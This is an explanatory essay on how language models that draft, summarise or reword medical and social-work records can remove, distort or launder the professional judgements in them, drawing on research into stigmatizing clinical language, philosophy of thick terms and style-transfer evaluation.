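# How language models' default style changes the judgements in professional records

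## Professional records, the judgements in them, and the models that rewrite them

A professional record is the running written account that doctors, nurses, social workers and similar professionals keep of the people in their care, such as a hospital chart or a social worker's case file. Much of it is observation, such as a blood pressure, a date or a patient's own words. The rest is judgement, as when a doctor writes that a patient is probably depressed or a social worker writes that a child is not safe at home. Sometimes a single verb can show that the writer did not believe what they heard. Evaluative content is anything in a record that expresses a judgement rather than an observation, including how far the writer believes or trusts someone.

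Many professionals now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft, shorten and reword their records. Unless instructed otherwise, a model writes in a default style that tends to be even and polite in its tone, vocabulary and grammar. A note that sounded like a tired doctor can end up sounding like a policy document. The rewrite may leave out the doctor's judgements, or word them so that nobody recognises them as judgements.

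### What a record is for

A record is first used at handover, when a night doctor takes over a patient they have never met and acts on what the day team wrote. Later, people with larger decisions to make read the same notes, such as a surgeon considering an operation, a panel allotting home care, or a judge. The Open University, writing about AI in social work, describes social workers' texts as a powerful way to move a case forward, partly because of their "insightful evaluation", and gives the court report as its example of a life-changing document. On that view, judgement is a large part of what the record is for, and a file containing only observations would be worse.

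Records also have legal weight. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccuracies in AI-generated case notes.

The person described in a record may also read it. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act requires that patients can see their notes online, free and in real time, as Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*. Patients can now read phrases that once passed between colleagues, such as "poor historian" for someone who gives a muddled account of their illness. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* cites a finding that about 10% of patients who read their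 records felt judged or offended.

*Words Matter* recounts experiments with invented cases that link stigmatizing language (wording that doubts, blames or disparages the person described) to more negative attitudes among the clinicians who read it. Patients' access to their records later gave researchers another reason to care about wording, which is to avoid hurting or alienating those patients. Both are reasons to leave out insults, but they can conflict when the writer doubts the patient, because a colleague may need to know about the doubt and the patient will dislike reading it.

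Neutral wording is also harder to specify than it looks. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) gives "The patient refused to cooperate again despite multiple reminders" as an example of stigmatizing language and "The patient declined the procedure after risks and benefits were discussed" as an example of acceptable language. The paper does not present the second sentence as a rewrite of the first, and the two report different events. The second omits "again" and the reminders, and adds a discussion of risks and benefits. Anyone who used the pair as a template for rewording would change the facts along with the tone.

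### Why the wording lasts

People copy text from old records into new ones. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced from 2015 to 2020, and marked every run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of all the text was duplicated, and nearly 46% of the duplicated text came from a note by a different author. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.

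Steinkamp and colleagues attribute this to the way records are kept rather than to lazy doctors. Record software prompts every author for a new document at every encounter, and a hospital inpatient needs a fresh progress note each day, so copying old text into the latest note is the main way to keep a lasting fact where people will see it. In their account, copying also spreads errors, and there can eventually be too many copies to correct. Adjectives can spread this way too, and two residents (doctors in training) who took part in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* said that copy-forward carries bias and stigma into new notes. A smaller hospital audit, cited in *From Sentiment to Signal*, found copied content in 92.7% of residents' progress notes, and documentation errors in 58% of the notes with copying. Social workers in the Pennsylvania data wrote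 shorter notes with less duplication than doctors and nurses did.

The Pennsylvania count covers only exact copies, so it would miss most passages that a model had reworded, even if the judgement in them was five years old. A reader who suspects that a passage was copied can search for its words and find out who wrote them first, but that search no longer works once a model has reworded the passage. Provenance, the record of who said or judged something, when, and who or what reworded it, is already weak in a chart full of copied text. A model that paraphrases will weaken it further unless someone keeps the earlier versions.

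### Three ways a model enters the record

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note with a language model. A summarising tool condenses existing notes, turning a long chart into a page or the notes from a hospital stay into a discharge letter. The simplest use is rewording, in which a professional writes a note and asks a chatbot or the record software to make it clearer, more professional or more neutral. Neutral rewriting is meant to make the text sound impartial while keeping the facts.

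Researchers have better data on the adoption of AI scribes than on the other uses. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) puts adoption in June 2025 at 62.6% of US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of record software. That figure includes every hospital whose health system had installed a scribe or was installing one. A 2026 survey of health systems, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, found that 68% used AI for clinical note-taking.

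Fewer doctors use an AI scribe than work somewhere that has one. Doximity, an online network for US medical professionals, surveyed its members and found 29% using scribes or similar voice tools in the round that ended in January 2026, up from 20% the previous spring. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study of five US sites in which only 32% of scribe users ran the tool in more than half of their visits. So the share of notes that begin with a scribe is probably well below the share of hospitals that have bought one. It is probably also rising, since Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that by November 2026 more than half of the physicians in a newer Doximity survey used AI of some kind every day. In Britain, according to CARE (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute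 found AI transcription in use for social care at 85 local authorities, while 98% of general practitioners have access to it through a single supplier, though they may not all use it.

Summarising has grown faster. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of US physicians were using AI to generate chart summaries early in the year, up from 12% in 2024. The survey also reports a figure of 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes combined, but that category mixes summarising with drafting. Its headline figure of 81% of physicians using AI includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered; 72% reported at least one use. Summaries are appealing because there is so much to read. Steinkamp and colleagues estimate that a doctor with ten typical patients in a day has about 85 single-spaced pages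 to read. In England, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that more than half of local authorities use language models to support social workers, but does not split that figure by task.

There seems to be no count of how often AI is used to reword a finished note; neither the American Medical Association's published results nor Doximity's include one. The nearest evidence comes from social work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,179 US social workers between October 2025 and February 2026. In that sample, 63.5% had used AI in their current job, 32.5% used it for correspondence and reports, and 29.1% used it for clinical documentation. ChatGPT and other OpenAI products were the most common tools by a wide margin, at 44.7%. People mostly use a general chatbot by typing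 or pasting something into it, so a good part of this use is plausibly rewording, but the survey doesn't show how much. In England, Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* lists case-recording support among the most common AI tools in the profession; its own survey had only 155 respondents.

The lack of a count is awkward because rewording is the use most directly relevant to what models do to judgements, given the material the model has to work from.

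An AI scribe works from audio, so it cannot record a judgement that nobody spoke aloud. Doctors seldom tell patients that they don't believe them. Rebecca Andrews, a practising physician, made a related point in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, saying that clinicians pick up on "the body language, the hesitation" but don't say these things out loud, so the scribe leaves them out. Andrews was responding to a study of 11 scribe tools in which raters, who did not know which notes were which, scored the AI notes below notes that clinicians had written from the same recordings. If a scribe's draft shows no doubt about a patient, the most likely explanation is that nobody voiced any, rather than that the model removed it. Finding that scribes' notes are milder than doctors' own would therefore be weak evidence of how models treat judgements.

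Scribes can also invent information, which is a different problem from losing or altering a judgement that someone made. One of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. CARE describes mistaken warnings of suicidal ideation in official care records.

A summarising tool starts from text that contains judgements, but it has to drop most of that text, so a doctor's suspicion may be missing from the summary because of limited space rather than tone. When a model rewords a note, the judgement is already on the page and the professional has asked only for better wording, so any difference in the new version comes from the model. These uses overlap in practice. For example, a doctor may correct a scribe's draft, add an opinion they didn't voice in the room, and then ask a model to tidy the note, which makes it a case of rewording.

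### A constructed note

The following note is fictional. Two of its phrases follow patterns that Park, Saha and colleagues found in 600 notes by 138 physicians at a US teaching clinic (*Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, 2021).

> Woman, 74, second fall this month. Daughter found her on the kitchen floor. Claims she did not hit her head. Difficult and demanding with staff, as always. Blood pressure 148/84 lying, 119/76 standing. Fall likely due to the drop in blood pressure. Daughter thinks her mother has stopped looking after herself. Not safe to go home alone.

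The age, the kitchen floor and the blood pressures are observations. Nearly everything else is evaluative content, and it comes in five kinds.

In a patient's notes, "Difficult and demanding with staff, as always" is a disparagement, a negative judgement of the person. She may have rung the bell nine times in an hour, or been in pain when nobody came. The note records only the judgement, and "as always" applies it to every earlier visit.

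"Claims" is a doubt marker, a word that signals disbelief in someone's account. Park and colleagues also list "supposedly" and "insists", and found physicians putting a patient's words in quotation marks to the same effect. The doubt in this note matters because a 74-year-old woman who has had a blow to the head may need a scan. The basis for the writer's doubt is unknown. It could be a bruise, the fact that no one saw her fall, or simply dislike of the patient.

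"Not safe to go home alone" is a professional assessment, which is a judgement that the writer is qualified and expected to make. It's the sentence the next team most needs.

"Likely" is a hedge, a word that shows how sure writers are of their own conclusions. Hedges are easy to confuse with doubt markers, which also express a degree of belief but apply to what somebody else said. "Apparently" can be either, depending on the context.

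The sentence about the daughter contains a reported judgement, which is a judgement made by the patient or the family that the writer passes on without accepting or rejecting it. A later reader needs to know that it came from the daughter to decide how much weight to give it, because she may see her mother every day or may have flown in last night.

Park and colleagues' categories of negative language would cover the disparagement and the doubt marker. The researchers did not look for hedges or opinions about discharge, and had no reason to, since both are ordinary parts of medical writing. They did not count a plain "he has not been taking his blood pressure medication" as disapproval, or a remark on a patient's poor memory when the physician gave it as the reason for missed treatment. The same physicians also made positive judgements, calling patients charming, pleasant and inspiring. A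 professional's request to "make this neutral" does not distinguish between these kinds of statement. It applies to both the insult and the discharge assessment, so the model has to work out which of them the professional wanted removed.

### Removal, distortion and laundering

Three things can go wrong with a judgement in rewording, or go right, since some judgements deserve to disappear.

Removal means the judgement is no longer in the text. For example, "Claims she did not hit her head" becomes "Reports that she did not hit her head." The record still attributes the statement to the patient, but the next doctor has no sign that a colleague doubted it.

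Distortion means that a judgement is still in the record, but its strength, meaning or source has changed. For example, if a model rewrites "Fall likely due to the drop in blood pressure" as "Fall due to the drop in blood pressure", a working theory becomes a diagnosis, and the next doctor has less reason to look for another cause.

Laundering means that a judgement still shapes the text and influences its readers, but the wording no longer shows that it is a judgement or whose it is. For example, "Difficult and demanding with staff, as always" becomes "Longstanding pattern of challenging interactions with staff." The new line contains no word that would offend a reviewer, but it still leads the next nurse to expect trouble from this patient. It also makes one person's irritation read like a finding from a case history.

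Distortion and laundering are easy to confuse because both can involve a lost source. If a model rewrites the daughter's opinion as "Staff think she has stopped looking after herself", it distorts the record by attributing the opinion to the wrong people, but a reader can still see that it is an opinion and ask the staff about it. If the model writes "Ongoing self-neglect at home", it launders the opinion. The daughter's worry now reads as a condition the patient has, in the vocabulary of an official assessment, and the record no longer names anyone to ask. This version also changes the strength of the claim, which is distortion, so a single edit can do both.

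The labels therefore apply to one judgement at a time. In rewording the constructed note, a model could drop the doubt, harden the diagnosis, launder the insult and leave "Not safe to go home alone" unchanged. A reader needs the original beside the new version to tell which of these happened, because the new version alone reads as a calm, competent note about a woman who fell.

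## How judgemental wording in a record affects later decisions

Neutral rewriting matters mainly because the wording of a record can affect what its readers do next. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments with vignettes, which are short invented cases. Researchers write a harsh and a neutral version of the same case and randomly assign each reader one of them. If the two groups then answer differently, the wording is the likely reason.

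### Experiments with invented patients

Later papers seem to rely most on a 2018 experiment whose researchers included Mary Catherine Beach and Saha, who also worked on the 600-note study of physicians' language (Undark, *The Invisible Effect Medical Notes Could Have on Care*, 2023). They gave 413 medical students and residents at a US teaching hospital one of two versions of a note about Mr. R, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. In the harsh version, Mr. R insists that his pain is "still a 10" and refuses his oxygen mask, while in the neutral version he still has 10/10 pain and is not tolerating the mask. The harsh version also calls opioids "narcotics" and mentions that he had been hanging out with friends outside McDonald's. The researchers based the harsh version on text from real records at the same hospital.

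Readers of the harsh note had more negative attitudes toward Mr. R, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose his pain treatment, which was scored from 2 to 7 for intensity. Those who read the harsh note averaged 4.7, and those who read the neutral note averaged 5.3. (These are the corrected figures; the abstract still has older ones.) The 4.8-point difference in attitudes between the two notes was larger than the 3.4-point difference between residents and students. The residents, who had more training, were more negative than the students.

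The two notes differed in about 20 places, and the experiment did not test which differences mattered. Respondents who sensed hostility in the harsh note often pointed to a remark about the girlfriend's shoes on the bed and to a request for a bus token, but leaving those details out changes a note's content more than its wording. Even the two descriptions of the oxygen mask differ in meaning, since refusing a mask is a choice and not tolerating one is a physical difficulty. So the experiment is good evidence that a hostile note changes how trainees respond to a patient, but weaker evidence that rewording the same facts would undo the change.

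Readers could often see the hostility in the harsh note. Only 45% of readers given that note thought its author had a neutral or positive attitude to Mr. R, compared with 88% of those given the neutral note. Many could pick out the loaded phrases when asked, but they had already made their own judgements with those phrases in front of them.

A single label can change some of the judgements clinicians make about a person. In *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?* (2010), Kelly and Westerhoff gave 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences a paragraph about a man described as either "a substance abuser" or "having a substance use disorder". The man was having trouble complying with court-ordered treatment (Chestnut Health Systems, 2010). Clinicians who read "abuser" agreed more that he was personally to blame and should be punished, but they did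 not rate him as a greater threat to society. The groups also did not differ on a third scale, which measured whether they saw him as a victim who needed treatment, though that scale was the least reliable of the three and could have missed a small difference.

Later papers tend to make this result sound stronger. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* cites it, along with a companion study, for the claim that clinicians were less likely to recommend treatment for people labelled substance abusers. The treatment scale in the clinicians' experiment doesn't support that claim. The companion study used a different design. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *The real stigma of substance use disorders*, participants considered two differently labelled people together and chose which of them each statement fitted. That makes the contrast between the labels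 hard to miss, whereas a doctor reading a chart normally sees only one label.

The most recent of these experiments has a clearer medical outcome and a smaller effect. In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 366 medical students from three Chicago-area schools to treat a fictional patient in opioid withdrawal. The 191 students who read the stigmatizing version of the case chose less effective treatment than the others (p = 0.027). Wording accounted for about 1.3% of the variation in students' answers, while the amount of teaching they had received about addiction accounted for 3.3%. That teaching was not randomly assigned, however, so keener students may have sought out more of it.

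None of these readers had a patient in front of them. A doctor who meets the real Mr. R can look at him and ask about the pain, which might weaken the note's effect. But a doctor with 12 people waiting may rely on the note more than a study volunteer does. The sickle cell researchers point out that their harsh note contained more loaded phrases than a typical one, so a single ordinary note probably has less effect. However, a patient with a long history has many notes, and no vignette study here tested the effect of repeating the same label in all of them.

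### What researchers count as stigmatizing

Researchers who look for judgemental wording in real records define it in different ways. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* uses three categories from research on how stigma spreads: marking someone as other, blaming them, and suggesting that they are dangerous. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, sort wording by what the writer is commenting on. One category covers credibility and obstinacy, another covers compliance with treatment, and another covers descriptions of behaviour, even ones as short as "Pt agitated". They also count misgendering, or referring to a patient by the wrong gender.

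*Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of stigmatizing language, based on maternity notes. Besides doubt, disapproval and "difficult patient", the list includes decisions the clinician announces without consulting the patient, and unnecessary details that mark someone as privileged or marginal, such as the baby's father being a lawyer. It also includes disparaging remarks about colleagues, as in "Nurse states IV 'infiltrated,' but it was fine."

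One of Scroggins and colleagues' examples under "difficult patient" contains no rude word. Only "however" conveys suspicion, in a note that the examination was unchanged, "however now" the patient complained of contraction pain. The same researchers list "states" and "reports" as preferred, respectful verbs, yet "states" appears in several of their stigmatizing examples. A search for particular words would miss the suspicion in "however" and could not determine whether "states" was respectful or stigmatizing in a given record.

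People also find these judgements difficult. Pairs of trained annotators read 1,771 of the maternity notes and at first agreed 72% of the time, a kappa of 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was above 0.9 in the data used in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025), where annotators judged sentences that already contained a suspect word such as "noncompliant". Deciding whether a particular use of such a word is unfair seems much easier than finding unfair wording in a whole note.

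### How common it is, and in whose records

Published rates of stigmatizing language in medical notes range from under 3% to over 60%. The low figure comes from *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, which found such language in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes from one academic medical center in 2018. The rate was 6.9% for patients with diabetes, based on terms specific to diabetes, and 0.7% for patients with chronic pain.

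Weiner and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Chen and colleagues cite, found rates between 42.8% and 59.1%, depending on the type of note. Part of the difference is that their search covered only patients with substance-related diagnoses and used the US National Institute on Drug Abuse's list of words to avoid, according to the American Society of Addiction Medicine's page *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (2023). In that group, one ordinary phrase can produce most of the matches. In a separate set of 221 hospital encounters, 29% contained stigmatizing language, and 63 of the 66 instances were "substance abuse" instead of the preferred "substance use". Doctors don't always choose such phrases themselves. Lindsey Ulin, a palliative care physician, notes in Doximity's *When AI Writes the Medical Record, Who Controls the Stigma?* that stigmatizing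 terms appear in billing codes and dropdown menus.

The figures also depend on what is counted. Weiner and colleagues also report that most patients had at least one note with such wording. That is more likely than any single note containing it, since a patient with 40 notes has 40 chances. Chen and colleagues' figure of 64.4% is a share of sentences, all chosen because they contained a suspect expression. It means that about a third of suspect expressions were harmless in context, but it doesn't measure how common stigmatizing notes are.

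Word lists can also produce very different rates from similar vocabulary. *Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied a list from the 2.5% study to intensive care notes from a Boston hospital and flagged 21.5% of them. Its list includes "compliant" and "adherent", so a note that praises someone for taking their tablets counts as stigmatizing. The 2.5% figure is itself best treated as rough, because the count behind it must have used a narrower rule than the study's printed list suggests. "Failure" is on that list and appears 25,899 times in the study's notes, and "abuse" appears another 5,768 times. The 1,197 flagged notes can't plausibly account for all of those, since "failure" alone would have to appear more than 21 times in each.

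Differences between groups of patients within one study are more informative, because the same list of stigmatizing terms is applied to every patient's notes. The admission notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain stigmatizing language than those about white patients (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18), a relative increase of about 27%. A few hostile clinicians did not account for this difference. More experienced physicians used such language somewhat less.

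*Testimonial Injustice*, published by Beach and colleagues in 2021, takes its title from the philosophical term for giving someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review of the field, appears to describe that study when it reports up to 50% higher odds of doubting and stigmatizing language in physicians' notes about Black patients. Chen and colleagues' data point the same way. Among sentences with a possibly stigmatizing expression, annotators judged 71.5% of those about Black patients to be stigmatizing, against 63.7% of those about white patients. That comparison isn't adjusted for illness or any other factor, but it suggests that the same words may have a harsher meaning in notes about Black patients.

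In Weiner and colleagues' data, however, the gap between Black and white patients disappeared after statistical adjustment, according to the Center for Health Care Strategies' summary of the study (2025). Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues at the University of Chicago as evidence that Black patients' records contain more stigmatizing language. Sun and colleagues had built a list of 15 negative descriptors for that study. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) cut the list to seven words and used it to examine which patient attribute the words are linked to. They found at least one of the words in 15% of notes about patients with sickle cell disease and 14% of notes about patients with opioid use disorder, compared with 7% for Black patients without sickle cell disease. The figure was 3% for patients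 who were not Black and had none of the three diagnoses studied (sickle cell disease, chronic pain and opioid use disorder).

After adjustment, Wesevich and colleagues found no clear difference in the use of judgemental descriptors between patients with sickle cell disease and those with opioid use disorder. Only 35% of the sickle cell patients had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, and the researchers suspect that clinicians confuse needing opioids with being addicted to them. That is plausible, but the most common descriptor was "refuse", and people who spend a lot of time in hospital have more opportunities to refuse treatment. Counting words cannot distinguish between these explanations.

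### From wording to real care

The vignette studies randomized their readers, so the difference in answers can be attributed to wording. Evidence from real care is almost all correlational. Park and colleagues describe a survey of 655 emergency physicians in which those who used the word "sickler" tended to have more negative attitudes to patients with sickle cell disease, and those attitudes were associated with poorer adherence to guidelines on treating pain. This is useful evidence that a word can reveal what its writer thinks, but it doesn't show that the word caused poorer care, because a physician with the same attitude who avoided the word might treat patients just as badly.

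It can also be hard to tell from records whether wording affected a later decision. If patients with "drug seeking" in their notes receive less pain relief, the phrase may have influenced the prescriber, the prescriber may have written it to justify a decision already made, or something in the patients' history may explain both the phrase and the decision. *Words Matter*, a 2025 study of people in treatment for opioid addiction, leaves it to future research whether differences in wording contribute to differences in outcome. A few clinicians interviewed for *There's a lot of people who love them* were unconvinced that language matters if the patient gets standard treatment. Patients in the same study strongly preferred respectful wording and said it improved their rapport with clinicians. Stigmatizing language could worsen care even without influencing other clinicians, by discouraging patients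 from returning. In one survey that Chen and colleagues cite, 19% of patients said they would avoid future appointments with a physician who used such language about them.

Liu and colleagues tested how stigmatizing notes affect a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They analyzed 33,074 patients, and their results were considerably more mixed than Ulin's essay suggests. The essay says that a model trained on stigmatizing notes was less accurate at predicting deaths, and it describes the study as covering 60,000 admissions, which is the size of the whole database.

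The researchers trained a small model from scratch to predict from a patient's notes whether the patient would die, then deleted the listed words. When they deleted the words only from the notes used to test the trained model, it correctly predicted 58.3% of the deaths instead of 57.3%. Deleting the same number of random words made almost no difference.

Liu and colleagues also deleted the words from the training notes and trained the model again. With notes from the whole stay, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 86.4%. But recall, the share of actual deaths or survivals that the model correctly predicted, fell from 66.7% to 64.4% when averaged across the two groups. Since most patients survive, a model can gain accuracy by predicting survival more often, and that seems to have happened here. The published averages imply that the retrained model correctly predicted about 34% of the deaths, down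 from 46%. Liu and colleagues warn that a fall in recall is dangerous in medicine because it means missing patients at high risk.

When the model used only the first 24 hours of notes, which is closer to a forecast a hospital could act on, the deletion barely changed its F1 score (which balances false alarms against missed cases), from 64.2% to 64.1%. The best result was for fairness. The model had scored 3 points lower for Black patients than for white patients on those early notes, and the deletion almost eliminated that gap. These results concern a model's predictions, and the study contains no evidence that the wording affected whether any patient survived.

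### What a negative word can tell the next doctor

Some negative descriptions contain information that a colleague needs. Saha told Undark that the next physician has to know if a patient isn't taking their medication, because otherwise that physician may overprescribe. A doctor who sees high blood pressure in a patient supposedly taking three drugs for it may well add a fourth, and if the patient then takes all four, their blood pressure could fall dangerously low. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* acknowledges that physicians may struggle to document care accurately without a word such as "nonadherence", and that some facts will carry a stigma no matter how respectfully physicians write them.

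Liu and colleagues describe a patient who fell down some steps at home, lost consciousness, "was very combative" on coming round, and later died. The model's estimate of the risk of death was 48%, just under its threshold for a warning, and rose to 60% when the researchers deleted "combative". They conclude that the word had distorted the model's prediction. But aggression after a fall with loss of consciousness can be a sign of brain injury, and a doctor could infer that from the word even if the model did not, so deleting it would have removed a symptom from the record.

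Their wider results weakly suggest the same thing. The model did slightly better when they removed only the listed words written by the best-connected clinicians, those who shared the most patients with colleagues, than when they removed everybody's. Some of the remaining words may have helped it, but the difference was under half a point of F1 and could easily be chance.

The best argument for removing judgemental words is that a plain fact is nearly always more useful. A doctor who reads "Has not taken her tablets for three weeks because she can't afford them" knows to be careful about the dose and can also see a possible remedy. "Noncompliant" leaves out the reason, and as Chen and colleagues observe, it suggests poor self-management while ignoring the patient's resources and circumstances. Liu and colleagues suggest that the word may be informative when the writer ties it to a particular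 missed drug or appointment, but much less so as a general description of a person. Saha also worries that a negative portrayal gives the next clinician an opinion of the patient before they have met. If writers apply a label more readily to some groups than to others, that opinion will partly reflect the writer's attitudes.

This second argument is stronger for labels like "noncompliant", provided someone supplies the facts. The researchers could supply them in the neutral vignettes because they had invented the patient. A language model rewording a finished note has only the note. If the note says "noncompliant" without saying what the patient did or why, the model can keep the label, soften it, drop it or make something up.

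Wording that expresses doubt is harder to replace than a label. The constructed note gives no reason for the doubt in "Claims she did not hit her head", and only the person who wrote "claims" can supply one.

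## What it means to rewrite a sentence neutrally

Anyone who asks for a neutral version of a sentence assumes that a careful writer can change its tone without changing its facts. Sometimes that is true. "The wretched scan was clear" and "The scan was clear" report the same result. It is much less obvious which facts would remain if the tone were removed from "noncompliant", and philosophers have argued about such words for decades.

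### Words that describe and judge at once

A thick term, such as "cruel", "brave" or "noncompliant", both describes and evaluates. Thin terms, such as "good" and "wrong", express approval or disapproval and describe almost nothing. Bernard Williams gave the idea its standard form in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). In his account, the facts of a case settle whether a word like "treachery" applies, and someone who applies it normally has a reason to object to the act.

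R. M. Hare thought that a word like "cruel" combines a description, roughly "causes deep suffering", with the speaker's condemnation. On this view, a neutral rewrite could keep the description and drop the condemnation. Hilary Putnam replied in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that the description doesn't pick out the right cases. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be very cruel without causing obvious pain. Putnam concluded that people can identify cruel acts only by using "cruel" or a synonym, which requires them to see what is bad about those acts.

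Similarly, the obvious plain description for the medical word "noncompliant" is "did not take the medication as prescribed". That fits a woman who stopped her tablets because they made her faint and rang the clinic to say so, a man whose pharmacy had run out, and a man who couldn't be bothered. Many doctors would use "noncompliant" only for the last of these. If so, the plain description makes a wider claim as well as removing the blame, and the next doctor can no longer tell which of these reasons applies.

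Hare's successors have better versions of the separating view. In *From Thick to Thin* (2009), Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that a thick term contains a thin evaluation and an incomplete description. Roughly, an act is cruel if it is bad because of some features, to do with suffering, that the word doesn't specify. On this account, the surgeon wasn't cruel, because causing pain didn't make the act bad, and the evaluation and the description can still be named separately.

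Pekka Väyrynen goes further in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), arguing that the evaluation is something speakers normally convey by using a word like "lewd", not part of the word's meaning. People who reject the sexual morality behind "lewd" don't want to call a show either "lewd" or "not lewd", because both seem to accept the standard. "Noncompliant" has the same problem. A doctor who writes "She has not been noncompliant" is defending the patient but still treating the prescription as an order.

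Even if Elstein and Hurka are right that the parts are distinct, their account implies that someone rewording a record can't tell from the word alone which facts the writer had in mind. The disagreement therefore matters less for rewording than it might seem.

Doubt markers are easier to replace neutrally. "Claims" is close to "says" plus the writer's disbelief, so replacing it with "says" leaves a true and complete sentence, though the lost disbelief may have been useful to know about. Removing a hedge such as "likely" is more than a change of tone, because the hedge is part of the sentence's content.

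### How researchers score a change of style

Computer scientists study a version of this problem called text style transfer, which means changing a text's style, such as its formality or politeness, while keeping its content the same. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia, He and Liang, 2018), which introduced an influential method, is unusually explicit in assuming that a sentence can be split into style and content. The program counts which phrases are much more common in one style than in the other, deletes them, and treats what remains as the content. It then finds a similar sentence in the target style, borrows the corresponding phrases, and generates a new sentence from these and the remaining content.

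Researchers tested methods like this largely on turning bad reviews into good ones. A complaint about a rude waiter might become praise for a friendly waiter. That is a success if sentiment counts as style and the waiter as content, but to anyone choosing a restaurant, the content has changed. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care*, the protocol for a system that would find and replace stigmatizing language in nurses' notes, later listed this method, "delete, retrieve, and generate", among the techniques to test.

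Researchers usually score rewrites on style accuracy, content similarity and fluency. Style accuracy is the share of rewrites that a classifier, a program trained to sort texts by style, assigns to the intended style. Content similarity is how closely a rewrite's content matches the original or a version written by a person. Fluency is how natural a rewrite sounds, which researchers measure with human ratings or with the probability that a language model assigns to the text.

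One simple measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of distinct words in the original and B is the set of distinct words in the rewrite. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they share no words.

The constructed note about the 74-year-old woman contains 48 different words, counting each blood pressure reading as one. If a model deletes the last sentence, "Not safe to go home alone", 44 of those words remain and the model adds none, so the similarity is 44/48, or 0.92. If the model instead rewords this assessment as "Unsafe to return home by herself", the note shares 45 words with the original and adds three, so the similarity is 45/51, or 0.88, which is lower than if the model had deleted the assessment. If the model writes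 "Safe to go home alone", the similarity is a perfect 1, because "not" still appears in the sentence about her head.

Neither of the other scores would catch the deletion. The missing sentence contained no loaded words, so a style classifier would not favour the version that keeps it, and the remaining sentences are as fluent as before. Better similarity measures compare numerical representations of meaning instead of counting words, and these should rate "unsafe" as a close match for "not safe". But the discharge assessment is one short sentence out of eight, and in a real chart it might be one out of several hundred. It therefore counts for little in an overall similarity score, although it is most of what matters to the team planning her discharge. To give it the right weight, somebody has to decide in advance that it matters more than the detail about the kitchen floor.

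### What Wikipedia editors change, and what models change

Large collections of biased sentences paired with neutral versions are rare. Wikipedia's edit history can supply one because editors often cite the site's Neutral Point of View policy when they reword something. In 2020, Pryzant and colleagues started from 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019, kept those that editors had justified on grounds of neutrality, and built a collection of sentence pairs called the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. They then trained a model to make the same changes. On edits where the bias lay in a single word, the model's output matched the editor's version 46% of the time, according to *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024). By comparison, people in an earlier study who were asked to guess the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence were right only 37% of the time.

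Ashkinaze and colleagues repeated the exercise with general-purpose chatbots that had no special training for it. The models they tested are now well out of date (the best was a version of GPT-4 from January 2024), but few other studies compare models' neutral rewrites with experts' so closely.

The models were poor at recognising bias. On an equal mix of biased and corrected sentences, the best combination of model and instructions was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including Wikipedia's neutrality policy in the instructions made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 classified 83% of the sentences as biased when it had no examples, while Mistral-Medium tended to classify sentences as neutral.

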